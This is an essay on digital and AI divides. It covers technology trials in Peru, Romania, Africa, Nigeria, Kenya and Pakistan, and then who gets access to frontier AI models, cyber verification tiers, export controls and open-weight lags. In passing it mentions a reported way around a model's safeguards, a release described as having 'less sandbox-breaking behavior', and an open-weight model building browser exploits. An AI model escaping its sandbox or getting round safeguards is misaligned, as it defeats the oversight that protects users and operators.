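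After about 15 months, the schools with laptops had 1.18 computers per pupil and the others had 0.12. In the week before the survey, 82 percent of pupils in the laptop schools had used a computer at school, compared with 26 percent in the other schools.

Pupils given laptops in the trial did not learn more mathematics or Spanish. Education researchers usually measure gains in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely pupils' scores are spread. A gain of 0.2 would move an average pupil past about eight of every hundred classmates. The estimated gain from the laptops was 0.003, with a margin of error of about 0.11 in either direction, so the trial rules out all but a small benefit.

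Cristia and colleagues looked for the reason and found that pupils did not spend more time on homework, attend school more often or read more, although each laptop came with 200 books and only a quarter of the children in the other schools had more than five books at home. Many used the laptops for games, music and recording videos. The laptops had little software for the mathematics and language curriculum, and teachers had no clear instructions on how to use them in lessons. Hardly any schools had internet access. Some head teachers kept the laptops at school because the government would not replace lost or broken ones, and only about 40 percent of pupils had taken theirs home in the week before the survey.

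The pupils did score higher on tests of reasoning, verbal fluency and mental speed, by 0.11 standard deviations on average, about as much as a child would normally gain in five months. This result was on the edge of statistical significance, and it did not last. *Laptops in the Long Run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2025) followed 531 schools and their pupils for ten years. It found that the pupils became better at using computers, but it found no improvement in reasoning skills, school results, completion of secondary school or university enrollment. There was also some evidence that pupils in the laptop schools were slower to move up a grade.

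Romania gave poor families vouchers worth 200 euros towards a home computer. The government ranked applicants by income and gave out vouchers, starting with the poorest, until the money ran out. Families just above the cutoff had almost the same income as families just below it, so comparing the two shows what the voucher did. In 2008 the program gave out about 35,000 vouchers, and receiving one raised the chance of owning a home computer by more than 50 percentage points, according to a summary by the American research organization NBER.

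*Home Computer Use and the Development of Human Capital* (Malamud and Pop-Eleches, 2011) found that children whose families won a voucher for a home computer got significantly lower grades in mathematics, English and Romanian. They were better with computers and did somewhat better on a test of abstract reasoning. The harm was smaller where parents had rules about homework or computer use.

In both countries, children who owned a computer learned to use it but did no better in school subjects. The tests did not measure whether these computer skills helped them later at work, but in Peru the skills did not lead to more schooling.

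### Fast internet and jobs in Africa

Internet access can also help adults find work or run a business. Around 2010, companies laid undersea cables to one African country after another, and the faster connections reached places along the existing land cables first. *The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa* (Hjort and Poulsen, 2019) compares how employment changed near those land cables after the undersea cable arrived with how it changed farther away. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that employment in both kinds of place would have changed by the same amount without the undersea cable.

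"The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa" (Hjort and Poulsen, 2019) used three sets of surveys covering 12 countries and found large increases in employment near internet cables, with little sign that jobs had moved from elsewhere. Most of the new jobs were in skilled occupations, but less educated people gained too. Incomes rose, and in the countries with data on companies, more firms opened and exported. For a while this was the strongest evidence that better internet access made Africans richer.

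The results of Hjort and Poulsen (2019), *The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa*, have not held up well. Sangnier (2022), in *A (partial) replication study of Hjort and Poulsen (2019)*, reproduced most but not all of them from the published data. Roodman (2024), in a comment on the paper, found that the results largely disappear under reasonable changes to the analysis.

Roodman's most important objection concerns distance. Hjort and Poulsen counted a place as connected if it lay within 500 meters of a land cable. Roodman sees no clear technical reason for that limit, and most of the surveys cannot locate people so precisely. The Demographic and Health Surveys, one of the main sources, shift each location by up to two kilometers in towns and five in the countryside to protect people's privacy. Hjort and Poulsen therefore probably misclassified many people, both connected and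 unconnected. They also used satellite measurements of light at night as a sign of economic activity. The satellite changed at the end of 2009, just as the cables were arriving, and Roodman found that correcting for this weakened the result.

Roodman's work means that nobody can reliably estimate the effect of fast internet on jobs from the original study. It doesn't show that there was no effect, because location errors alone would normally hide a real effect instead of creating a false one. *Digital Infrastructure and Local Economic Development* covers the earlier period when African towns first got slow connections, and finds that early access raised the light from mid-sized towns at night by 10 percent. These towns got connected because they happened to lie between bigger ones, which makes the comparison fairer. But light at night is a crude measure of economic activity, and it can't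 show which residents gained.

### Chatbots as tutors

The best-known trial of AI in a poor country's schools took place in Edo State, Nigeria, in 2024. Martín De Simone and colleagues at the World Bank offered an after-school English program to first-year senior secondary pupils, who were about 15 years old. The pupils practiced with Microsoft Copilot, which ran on GPT-4, in a computer room twice a week for six weeks. Teachers gave them a starting prompt for each topic and helped when they got stuck.

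Pupils who won a place in the program by lottery scored 0.23 standard deviations higher in English than pupils who did not. They scored 0.31 higher on the full test, which also covered digital skills and knowledge of AI. They also did better on their regular end-of-year exams, which included material the program had not covered.

The World Bank described the gain from the six weeks as equal to 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary schooling. Pupils in poorer countries typically gain only about 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations in a year, so small gains convert into many years. The range matches the gain of 0.31 in the combined score, which included knowledge of the software the pupils had been using. The gain in English alone would equal 1.1 to 1.5 years.

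A more serious limitation of the trial is that pupils in the comparison group got no extra lessons, so the result combines the effect of the chatbot with the effect of about 18 more hours of English supervised by a teacher. A third group with the same sessions but no chatbot would have separated the two effects.

An older trial, of software that predated chatbots, gives some idea of how such a group might have done. Karthik Muralidharan and colleagues held a lottery for free places at after-school centers in Delhi. Pupils there spent half of each session on the software, which adjusted its questions to their level, and the other half in a small group with an assistant.

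| Country | What pupils got | Length | Gain in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peru | A laptop each, with no set lessons | 15 months | 0.003 in mathematics and Spanish combined |
| India | After-school lessons with adaptive software and an assistant | 4.5 months | 0.37 in mathematics, 0.23 in Hindi |
| Nigeria | After-school lessons with a chatbot and a teacher | 6 weeks | 0.23 in English |

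The tests were different, so the rows are only roughly comparable, but the large difference is between giving children a machine and giving them lessons on one. Similarly, *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru*, a brief by Cueto and colleagues on their results, notes that gains in learning tend to come from structured programs such as guided after-school sessions. It suggests that researchers study whether AI could make such teaching easier to provide widely. The Nigerian pupils made their gains in a third of the time the Indian pupils took, which favors the chatbot.

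A chatbot without this kind of structure can do harm. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran a trial with nearly a thousand high school pupils in Turkey. Some practiced mathematics with a plain version of GPT-4, and others with a version that teachers had set up to give hints and hold back the answers. The plain chatbot raised scores on the practice problems by 48 percent, and the tutoring version by 127 percent. On a later exam without AI, pupils who had used the plain chatbot scored 17 percent worse than those who had practiced without one, while pupils who had used the tutoring version scored about the same as those who had practiced without one.

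Most of the AI use for schoolwork that Daepp and Slaughter found in poor countries was probably closer to using the plain chatbot, because they studied people using a general-purpose tool on their own. A country could therefore lead the world in using AI for schoolwork and have worse exam results because of it.

### Chatbots as advisers

Owners of small businesses often lack advice that a larger firm would pay for. Nicholas Otis and colleagues tested whether AI could supply it in a five-month trial with 640 entrepreneurs in Kenya. Half could ask a business adviser based on GPT-4 for help over WhatsApp, and the other half got a standard business guide.

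On average the adviser made no difference to sales or profits. But entrepreneurs who had been doing well before the trial earned about 15 percent more with it, and those who had been doing badly earned about 8 percent less. Both groups asked for advice, but the weaker entrepreneurs tended to act on generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or spending more on advertising. The stronger ones were better at finding something that suited their business, such as a new source of power during blackouts.

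The size of these effects is uncertain. The profits of tiny firms vary widely from month to month, and dividing people by how well they did beforehand leaves fewer in each group. A first draft of the study also gave larger figures (a gain of about 20 percent and a loss of about 10 percent). The difference between the groups is better established than either figure alone.

Professionals have gained more clearly. In Nairobi, the clinic chain Penda Health and OpenAI tested a system that read clinicians' notes during a visit and warned them about possible mistakes. Robert Korom and colleagues (2025) compared clinicians who had the system with clinicians who did not, across 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics. Doctors who later reviewed a sample of the records found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors among the clinicians who had it. Patients in both groups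 were about equally likely to feel better. Most people who visit a clinic recover anyway, so a study would need to be much bigger to detect a difference in health. OpenAI had an interest in the result.

In Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave doctors 20 hours of training in using AI and then asked them to work through written cases. Those who could use GPT-4o scored 71 percent for their reasoning, and those with only the usual references scored 43 percent. In a second trial, the team put deliberate mistakes into some of the AI's advice. Doctors who received the faulty advice scored 73 percent, compared with 85 percent for those whose advice had no mistakes, even though all had been trained to check it. Written cases are easier than real patients because the relevant facts have already been picked out.

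### Does AI help weaker users more?

AI could shrink the third-level divide, the gap in benefits, if it helps weaker users most, but will widen the divide if it helps stronger users most. Good studies support each possibility.

The best evidence that less skilled users gain more from AI comes from customer support. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,172 agents, most of them in the Philippines, as their employer introduced software that suggested replies during chats with customers. The agents resolved 15 percent more problems per hour on average. The newest and least skilled improved by 30 percent or more, while the best hardly improved. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang found that ChatGPT also narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger writers among American professionals.

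In Kenya the gap between strong and weak businesses widened. In Nigeria nearly all pupils gained, but those who had done better at school beforehand gained more. (Girls, who had started behind, gained more than boys.)

The kind of task explains much of the difference. Support agents all face the same few hundred problems, and the software had learned from the best agents' chats. A weak agent who copies its suggestion gives roughly the answer a strong agent would have given, and finds out within minutes whether the customer is satisfied. An entrepreneur asks a new question about a particular shop and gets a list of plausible ideas. The entrepreneur must then choose one, carry it out and wait weeks to see if it worked, and successful entrepreneurs are already good at choosing and carrying out ideas.

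Two questions therefore help to predict who will gain from AI on a given task:

- **Can the user follow the answer as it stands?** If so, AI replaces a skill that weaker users lack. If the user must select or adapt it, AI adds to a skill that stronger users have.
- **Does the user find out quickly when the answer is wrong?** If not, people who can't judge the answer for themselves will act on bad advice. The doctors in Pakistan shared this problem, although they were highly trained.

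Learning is a special case because the gain comes from the pupil's own effort. A chatbot that supplies finished answers helps weak pupils most with their homework but may leave them knowing less. To use a chatbot well, pupils have to ask good questions and read the replies, which in Nigeria were in English. That probably explains why better pupils gained more there.

Like the comparison of access, the comparison of gains depends on the measure. In Delhi, weak and strong pupils gained about the same number of points from the software. But the weak pupils had been learning almost nothing in their ordinary classes, so the gain was much larger relative to their usual progress.

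None of these studies included the people who are furthest behind. The Kenyan entrepreneurs had phones that could run WhatsApp, and the Nigerian pupils had reached senior secondary school, which many Nigerian children never do. The Peruvian laptop trial did cover some of the poorest districts, but for practical reasons it left out 70 schools that taught in a language other than Spanish.

### From a trial to a whole country

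A trial measures the difference between people who have a tool and similar people who do not. The average gain could be smaller or larger if everyone had the tool. A Kenyan shopkeeper who sells more because of good advice may be taking customers from the shop next door, so the town as a whole would gain less than the trial suggests. University places are limited, so pupils who get in with the help of an AI tutor may displace others. But pupils can also share what they learned with brothers, sisters and friends, and a trial that compares them with those same friends will miss part of the benefit.

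The study of 5,172 customer support agents compared workers with and without the software inside one company, so it cannot show whether companies in rich countries will hire fewer agents in the Philippines once each agent can handle more customers. If they do, the software could narrow the gap between agents while reducing the number of jobs.

Simple arithmetic shows why equal gains per person can still widen the gap between countries. The growth theorist Charles Hulten showed that, as a first approximation, a productivity gain in one part of an economy raises total output in proportion to that part's size. For AI this gives

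G = s × a × g

where s is the share of the economy's work that AI can help with, a is the share of that work in which people actually use it, g is the gain in productivity when they do, and G is the gain for the whole country.

The International Monetary Fund estimated in 2024 that AI could affect about 60 percent of jobs in rich countries and 26 percent in low-income ones, where more people farm or trade in markets. If AI can help with half of that work, s is 30 percent in a rich country and 13 percent in a poor one. Suppose people use AI for 40 percent of the work it can help with in the rich country and 20 percent in the poor one, and that it raises their productivity on that work by 15 percent in both, as it did for the support agents. The rich country then gains 1.8 percent and the poor one about 0.4 percent. To match the rich country, the poor one would need AI to raise productivity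 by 69 percent on the tasks people used it for.

The shares are illustrative assumptions, and they leave out any new kinds of work that AI might create. Trials measure only g. The other two terms describe how much of a country's work involves the technology. This is close to what Comin and Mestieri call intensity of use, and they found that differences in it widened income gaps between countries in the twentieth century.

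A poor country could still have a larger g. In a clinic with no specialist or a school with too few teachers, the alternative to AI is often no help at all, while a doctor in a rich country can ask a colleague. Comparing the same AI system in a well-staffed clinic and an understaffed one would test this. The trials described here used different tools on different tasks, so their results can't be compared that way.

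The trials were also short. The Nigerian program lasted six weeks and the Kenyan one five months. In Peru, the early gain in reasoning appeared equal to five months' progress after little more than a year, but it had disappeared when researchers tested again. No chatbot trial has yet run long enough to rule out the same result.

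## Access to the strongest AI systems

Pupils in the 2024 Nigerian trial practiced English with a chatbot running on GPT-4, which was then close to the best model anyone could buy. Poor users do not always get a model that good, and user counts do not show which model people have. Phones and free plans are spreading access to some AI, but access to the strongest systems depends more on whom a few companies, and sometimes their governments, allow to use them.

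### Between the laboratory and the user

The company that trains a new model has access to it before anyone else. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. In July 2025 it announced that an unreleased model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and that it would not release one as good for several months. Outsiders can't measure how far ahead unreleased models are, so published estimates of who is behind whom usually use the best released model as the baseline.

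The company then decides where to offer the model. OpenAI publishes a list of the countries whose developers may use its models. In mid-2026 the list included Chad, Somalia, South Sudan and every other low-income country except North Korea and Syria. It also left out China, Russia, Iran, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela. These eight countries have about 1.7 billion inhabitants, a fifth of the world's population. Politics matters more than income here, since OpenAI allows programmers in Niger to use its models but not far richer ones in Shanghai.

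Anthropic restricts access to Claude partly by who owns the customer. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars a company in Singapore, for example, from using Claude if a Chinese firm owns more than half of it. Anthropic's reasons were that Chinese law can force firms to share data with the intelligence services, and that Chinese developers could train their own models on Claude's answers.

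Price matters more for the strongest models than for a free chatbot. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released for general use in November 2026, costs developers $40 per million tokens it writes, according to TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, an entry in a software directory. GPT-5 costs $10. Subscribers to Claude's Pro plan have to buy extra credits to use Fable, so a monthly subscription that already takes a large share of an average income in a poor country doesn't include the company's best model. Anthropic makes exceptions. In *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026), it offered a free or discounted one-year subscription to 10,000 researchers around the world, or about one in 900.

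### One model, two releases

The last barrier to access is approval. On November 9, 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. Fable 5.2 has safeguards, including software that blocks requests that look dangerous, chiefly in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5.2 is the same model at the same price with many of those safeguards removed, and only approved organizations and security professionals may use it. The two should perform alike for most work, but a security team would notice the difference, because in October Anthropic described the safeguards on its general models as blocking "most cyber work." The safeguards have since become less strict, and Fable 5.2 blocked 55 percent fewer requests in early tests, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026).

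Security professionals apply through a scheme with three tiers, which Anthropic sets out in its help page *Cyber Verification Program*.

| Tier | Who may apply | Work it covers | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organizations and individuals | Responding to attacks, analyzing malware, checking flaws | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organizations | Authorized test attacks | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
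| Specialized Access | Organizations | Test attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Up to 25 | None |

Anthropic does not list eligible countries for the scheme, but applicants need a paid plan, so they must be somewhere Anthropic does business. An individual must show a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie. A testing firm that wants Red Team Access needs a recognized accreditation, credit for a recently discovered flaw or something comparable. Without any of these, it must have existed for a year, employ at least two certified testers and supply evidence of recent work. Anthropic and the US government review every application for Specialized Access together, so a Kenyan power company that applied would need a foreign government to look over its plans.

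Biomedical organizations apply through a separate program. OpenAI has one too, and laboratories ask their account representative for an application. Small university laboratories may not have a representative, unlike large drug companies.

Anthropic opened access in stages. In April 2026, about 50 partners got an early version called Mythos Preview to search their own software for flaws. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that roughly 150 more organizations in over 15 countries got access in June, and Business Today (2026) reported that India was one of those countries. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

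Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government seemed to be worried about a way around Fable's safeguards. The company said a demonstration it had reviewed exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, described the order as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

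On June 30, the Commerce Department lifted its export restrictions on Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026), but ERP Today's *life sciences AI* reported that only approved American organizations could then use Mythos 5. The European Union's cybersecurity agency had access by September (The News International, *EU cybersecurity agency granted access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 model for testing*, 2026). In October, Anthropic added Mythos to the three-tier scheme. Independent researchers could then apply for access, six months after the first 50 partners received it.

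### Where the models and the chips are

Every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that combines many benchmarks into one score. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* from late 2025 found that only seven countries had models near the frontier. Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* reports that China trailed the United States by 5.3 months, South Korea by 5.9, France by 7.0, the United Kingdom by 7.7, Canada by 7.8 and Israel by 11.6. None of the seven is in Africa, Latin America or South Asia.

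Stanford's AI Index used a different measure, which put the best American and Chinese models only 2.7 percent apart (Caixin Global, 2026). Both measures can be right because scores bunch together near the top of a test, so a small gap in points can take months to close. For much the same reason, Slovenia was catching up with Denmark in percentages while falling behind in years.

Many companies make frontier models, but they are based in few countries. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the AI supply chain, measures this concentration with an index that adds the squares of each producer's percentage share, so a single producer would score 10,000. By company, the index was about 490 in 2025, equivalent to about 20 firms with equal shares. By country, it rose from 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026, though the 2026 figure seems to rest on only 23 models. In 2025, Chinese organizations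 released 79 of the 164 frontier models in the sample and American ones released 68, which gives an index of about 4,100. Concentration by country has therefore increased since 2023, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

Computing power is even more unevenly distributed. Microsoft estimates that the United States and China have 86 percent of the world's capacity in data centers of all kinds, with 53.7 and 31.9 gigawatts respectively, which leaves about 14 gigawatts for all other countries combined. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI-chip computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent to China. America's lead over China is less than two to one in data-center capacity and about seven to one in AI computing, although the second ratio is too high if the count misses chips made in China.

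Africa has more than 140 data centers, most of them in Nigeria, South Africa, Egypt and Kenya, according to *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (2026). Someone in Lagos chatting with a model hosted in Virginia will barely notice the distance, because the signal's round trip takes about a fifth of a second. A data center's location matters more to a hospital that must keep patients' records in the country, or to a university that wants to train its own model. It also matters when a foreign government can have the service switched off, as the June order showed.

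### Models anyone can download

Open-weight models avoid most of these filters, because neither the developer nor a government can switch off copies that people have downloaded. The order that stopped Fable 5 could not have stopped a model already on thousands of servers.

People who rely on open-weight models get new capabilities later than users of proprietary ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models took to match scores that proprietary models had already reached. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Epoch AI's average for 2026 is four months, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports a longer lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity.

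The four-month lag between open-weight models and the strongest systems is short compared with older digital divides, whereas internet use in low-income countries is about 25 years behind that in high-income ones. But the four-month estimate comes from general tests, which are a poor guide to performance in smaller languages, and the open-weight models of 2024 were far behind GPT-4o in African languages. A four-month lag would also matter more if models started to improve faster.

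Running the largest open-weight models takes expensive hardware. Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters, which take up a terabyte of memory at one byte each. Nvidia's H200, an AI chip, holds 141 gigabytes, so a single copy of the model needs at least eight of them. A server with eight H200s costs several hundred thousand dollars. Much smaller models run on a good laptop, but they are weaker.

Most people use large open-weight models through a company that runs them, so they still need a connection and some way to pay. But any company with the hardware can offer the same model, so customers who lose one supplier can find another, and suppliers compete on price. The Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, which covers a report by Mozilla, describes the Chinese models as drastically cheaper to use. In July 2026, Chinese open-weight models accounted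 for about 66 percent of activity on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, and American models accounted for 33 percent. OpenRouter attracts people who shop around, so these shares overstate how much the world uses Chinese models.

A poor country that relies on open-weight models thus depends largely on Chinese companies' willingness to keep publishing them.

### Rules on chips and models

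The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have divided countries into three groups. Eighteen allies and partners could have bought chips freely, most other countries would have had their imports capped, and a last group that included China and Russia could have bought none. The capped group included India, Brazil and Kenya, as well as Poland and Switzerland. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China.

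Most US export rules on AI chips targeted China, but the January 2025 rule would also have capped exports to poor countries that posed little threat. Few of these countries were near the cap, since they lacked the money and electricity for that many chips. The cap would have mattered most to countries that could afford large data centers but were not close American allies.

China also has a list of technologies that companies may not transfer abroad without a license. In 2020 it added recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses what an app shows each user.

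The American order of June did almost the reverse of the Chinese rules. It stopped foreigners from using a service that stayed on American computers, whereas the Chinese rules control the transfer of the technology itself and leave foreign users alone. Someone in Ghana who chats with a Chinese model would notice no change, but a Ghanaian company that wanted a Chinese firm to install its newest unpublished model in Accra might have to wait for a license. Chinese companies have kept publishing open-weight models under these rules.

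### Mainframes, supercomputers and browsers

Access to the strongest AI systems looks more like older parts of computing history than like the open internet. In 1998 a student in Delhi and a banker in New York who typed the same web address usually got the same page. The student's difficulty was the cost of the computer and the telephone line, and the website's owner seldom knew or cared where either user was.

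Around 1960 an IBM 7090 cost about $2.9 million, or $63,500 a month to rent, so hundreds of people shared one machine. Under time-sharing, which spread during the 1960s, users typed at terminals while a distant computer switched rapidly between them. They had accounts and quotas, and whoever ran the computer decided whose work came first. From 1964 Dartmouth College let any student use its system, but many other places required a funded project. Companies that sell AI ration it in much the same way, with message limits and priority for those who pay more.

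Time-sharing declined once people could buy their own computers, such as the Apple II, which cost $1,298 in 1977. Small open-weight models are the closest equivalent in AI. An Apple II could be useful without matching the latest mainframe, but whether a small model is good enough depends on the task. One that can explain a school lesson is worth having even if it is years behind, while someone defending against attackers who have a newer model needs something better.

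The January 2025 chip rule resembled earlier American controls on supercomputers. In 1995 the Clinton administration divided countries into four tiers and limited the speed of the computers each could buy without a license. For civilian buyers in a tier that included China, India and Russia, the limit was 7,000 million theoretical operations a second. Ordinary chips soon caught up. In 1999 Apple advertised its new desktop computer as a supercomputer because it was fast enough to fall under the rules. Officials kept raising the limit, which reached 190,000 million in 2002.

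Under export controls on computers, buyers could purchase ever faster machines, but never the fastest. A limit that rises as the fastest machines improve works like a fixed adoption lag, and limits on AI chips could have the same effect. Controls can also push a country to build its own machines. After the United States refused to sell India the Cray supercomputer it wanted, India founded a state computing center in 1988, and the center finished its first supercomputer in 1991. Chinese open-weight models show that a much larger country can now build its own AI systems at the frontier, or a few months behind it.

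The closest precedent for the two forms of Claude is the weaker web browsers of the 1990s. American law treated strong encryption as a munition, so Netscape offered an American version of its browser that protected traffic with 128-bit keys and a version for the rest of the world that used 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, searched them with some 120 workstations and two larger machines and broke a Netscape session in eight days. At the same speed, a 128-bit key would have taken about 300 trillion trillion times as long.

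The US ban on exporting strong encryption did not keep it from foreigners for long, because they wrote their own programs and copied American ones. In January 2000 the US government let companies export it to most customers. Some of the damage to security lasted longer, and in 2015 researchers found that about a third of the secure websites they scanned would still accept the old, weak keys made for export if an attacker tricked them into it.

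Netscape's weaker browser left foreign shoppers less safe, whereas Fable's safeguards hardly affect someone who wants help with a contract or a school essay. The American government's encryption rules sorted browser users by country, while Anthropic sorts Mythos users mainly by what they can prove about themselves. The June order was closer to the encryption rules because it was based on nationality alone.

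For most people, the history of the internet is still the better guide because it explains whether they can use a chatbot at all. More than two-thirds of people in low-income countries are not online. The other precedents explain which chatbot people get once they are connected, and they matter most to programmers, scientists, companies and governments.

### The head start

The main safety reason for restricting a model like Mythos is to give defenders time to repair software flaws before attackers can use a similar model to exploit them. Anthropic's first partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their software within about two months. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect over 100 million people. In June 2026 it expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to 12 months, possibly without safeguards, and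 it wanted defenders to use Mythos before then.

The worry is well founded. In a test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, by studying fixes that Firefox's makers had written but users had not yet received. Anyone can download GLM 5.3, so the test also shows that the head start is short.

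The objection is that the head start goes to organizations that are already ahead. A bank in London can get certificates, audits and accreditations more easily than a hospital in Malawi, though both may run the same software and face the same attackers. Defense Access partly answers this, since an independent researcher with a passport and a paid plan can apply. People who never applied also benefit, because when a partner fixes a flaw in a widely used program, everyone who installs the update is safer.

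Many people do not or cannot install security repairs. Cheap phones often stop receiving updates after two or three years, and people who struggle to afford a phone keep it longer. The Firefox test shows the risk, because attackers can study a repair and then attack people who don't have it yet. Finding flaws faster could therefore make people with old devices less safe unless the repairs reach them too.

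Even if the wait for each model is short, the inequality may last, because each new model can start a new queue. The organizations that get access first have months to find flaws, develop drugs or build products before anyone else can. Hilbert saw the same pattern with bandwidth, where each new generation of equipment reopened the gap. Access to Mythos has widened from 50 partners in April to any verified security professional in October. But in June, when about 200 organizations had access, Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need models this strong.
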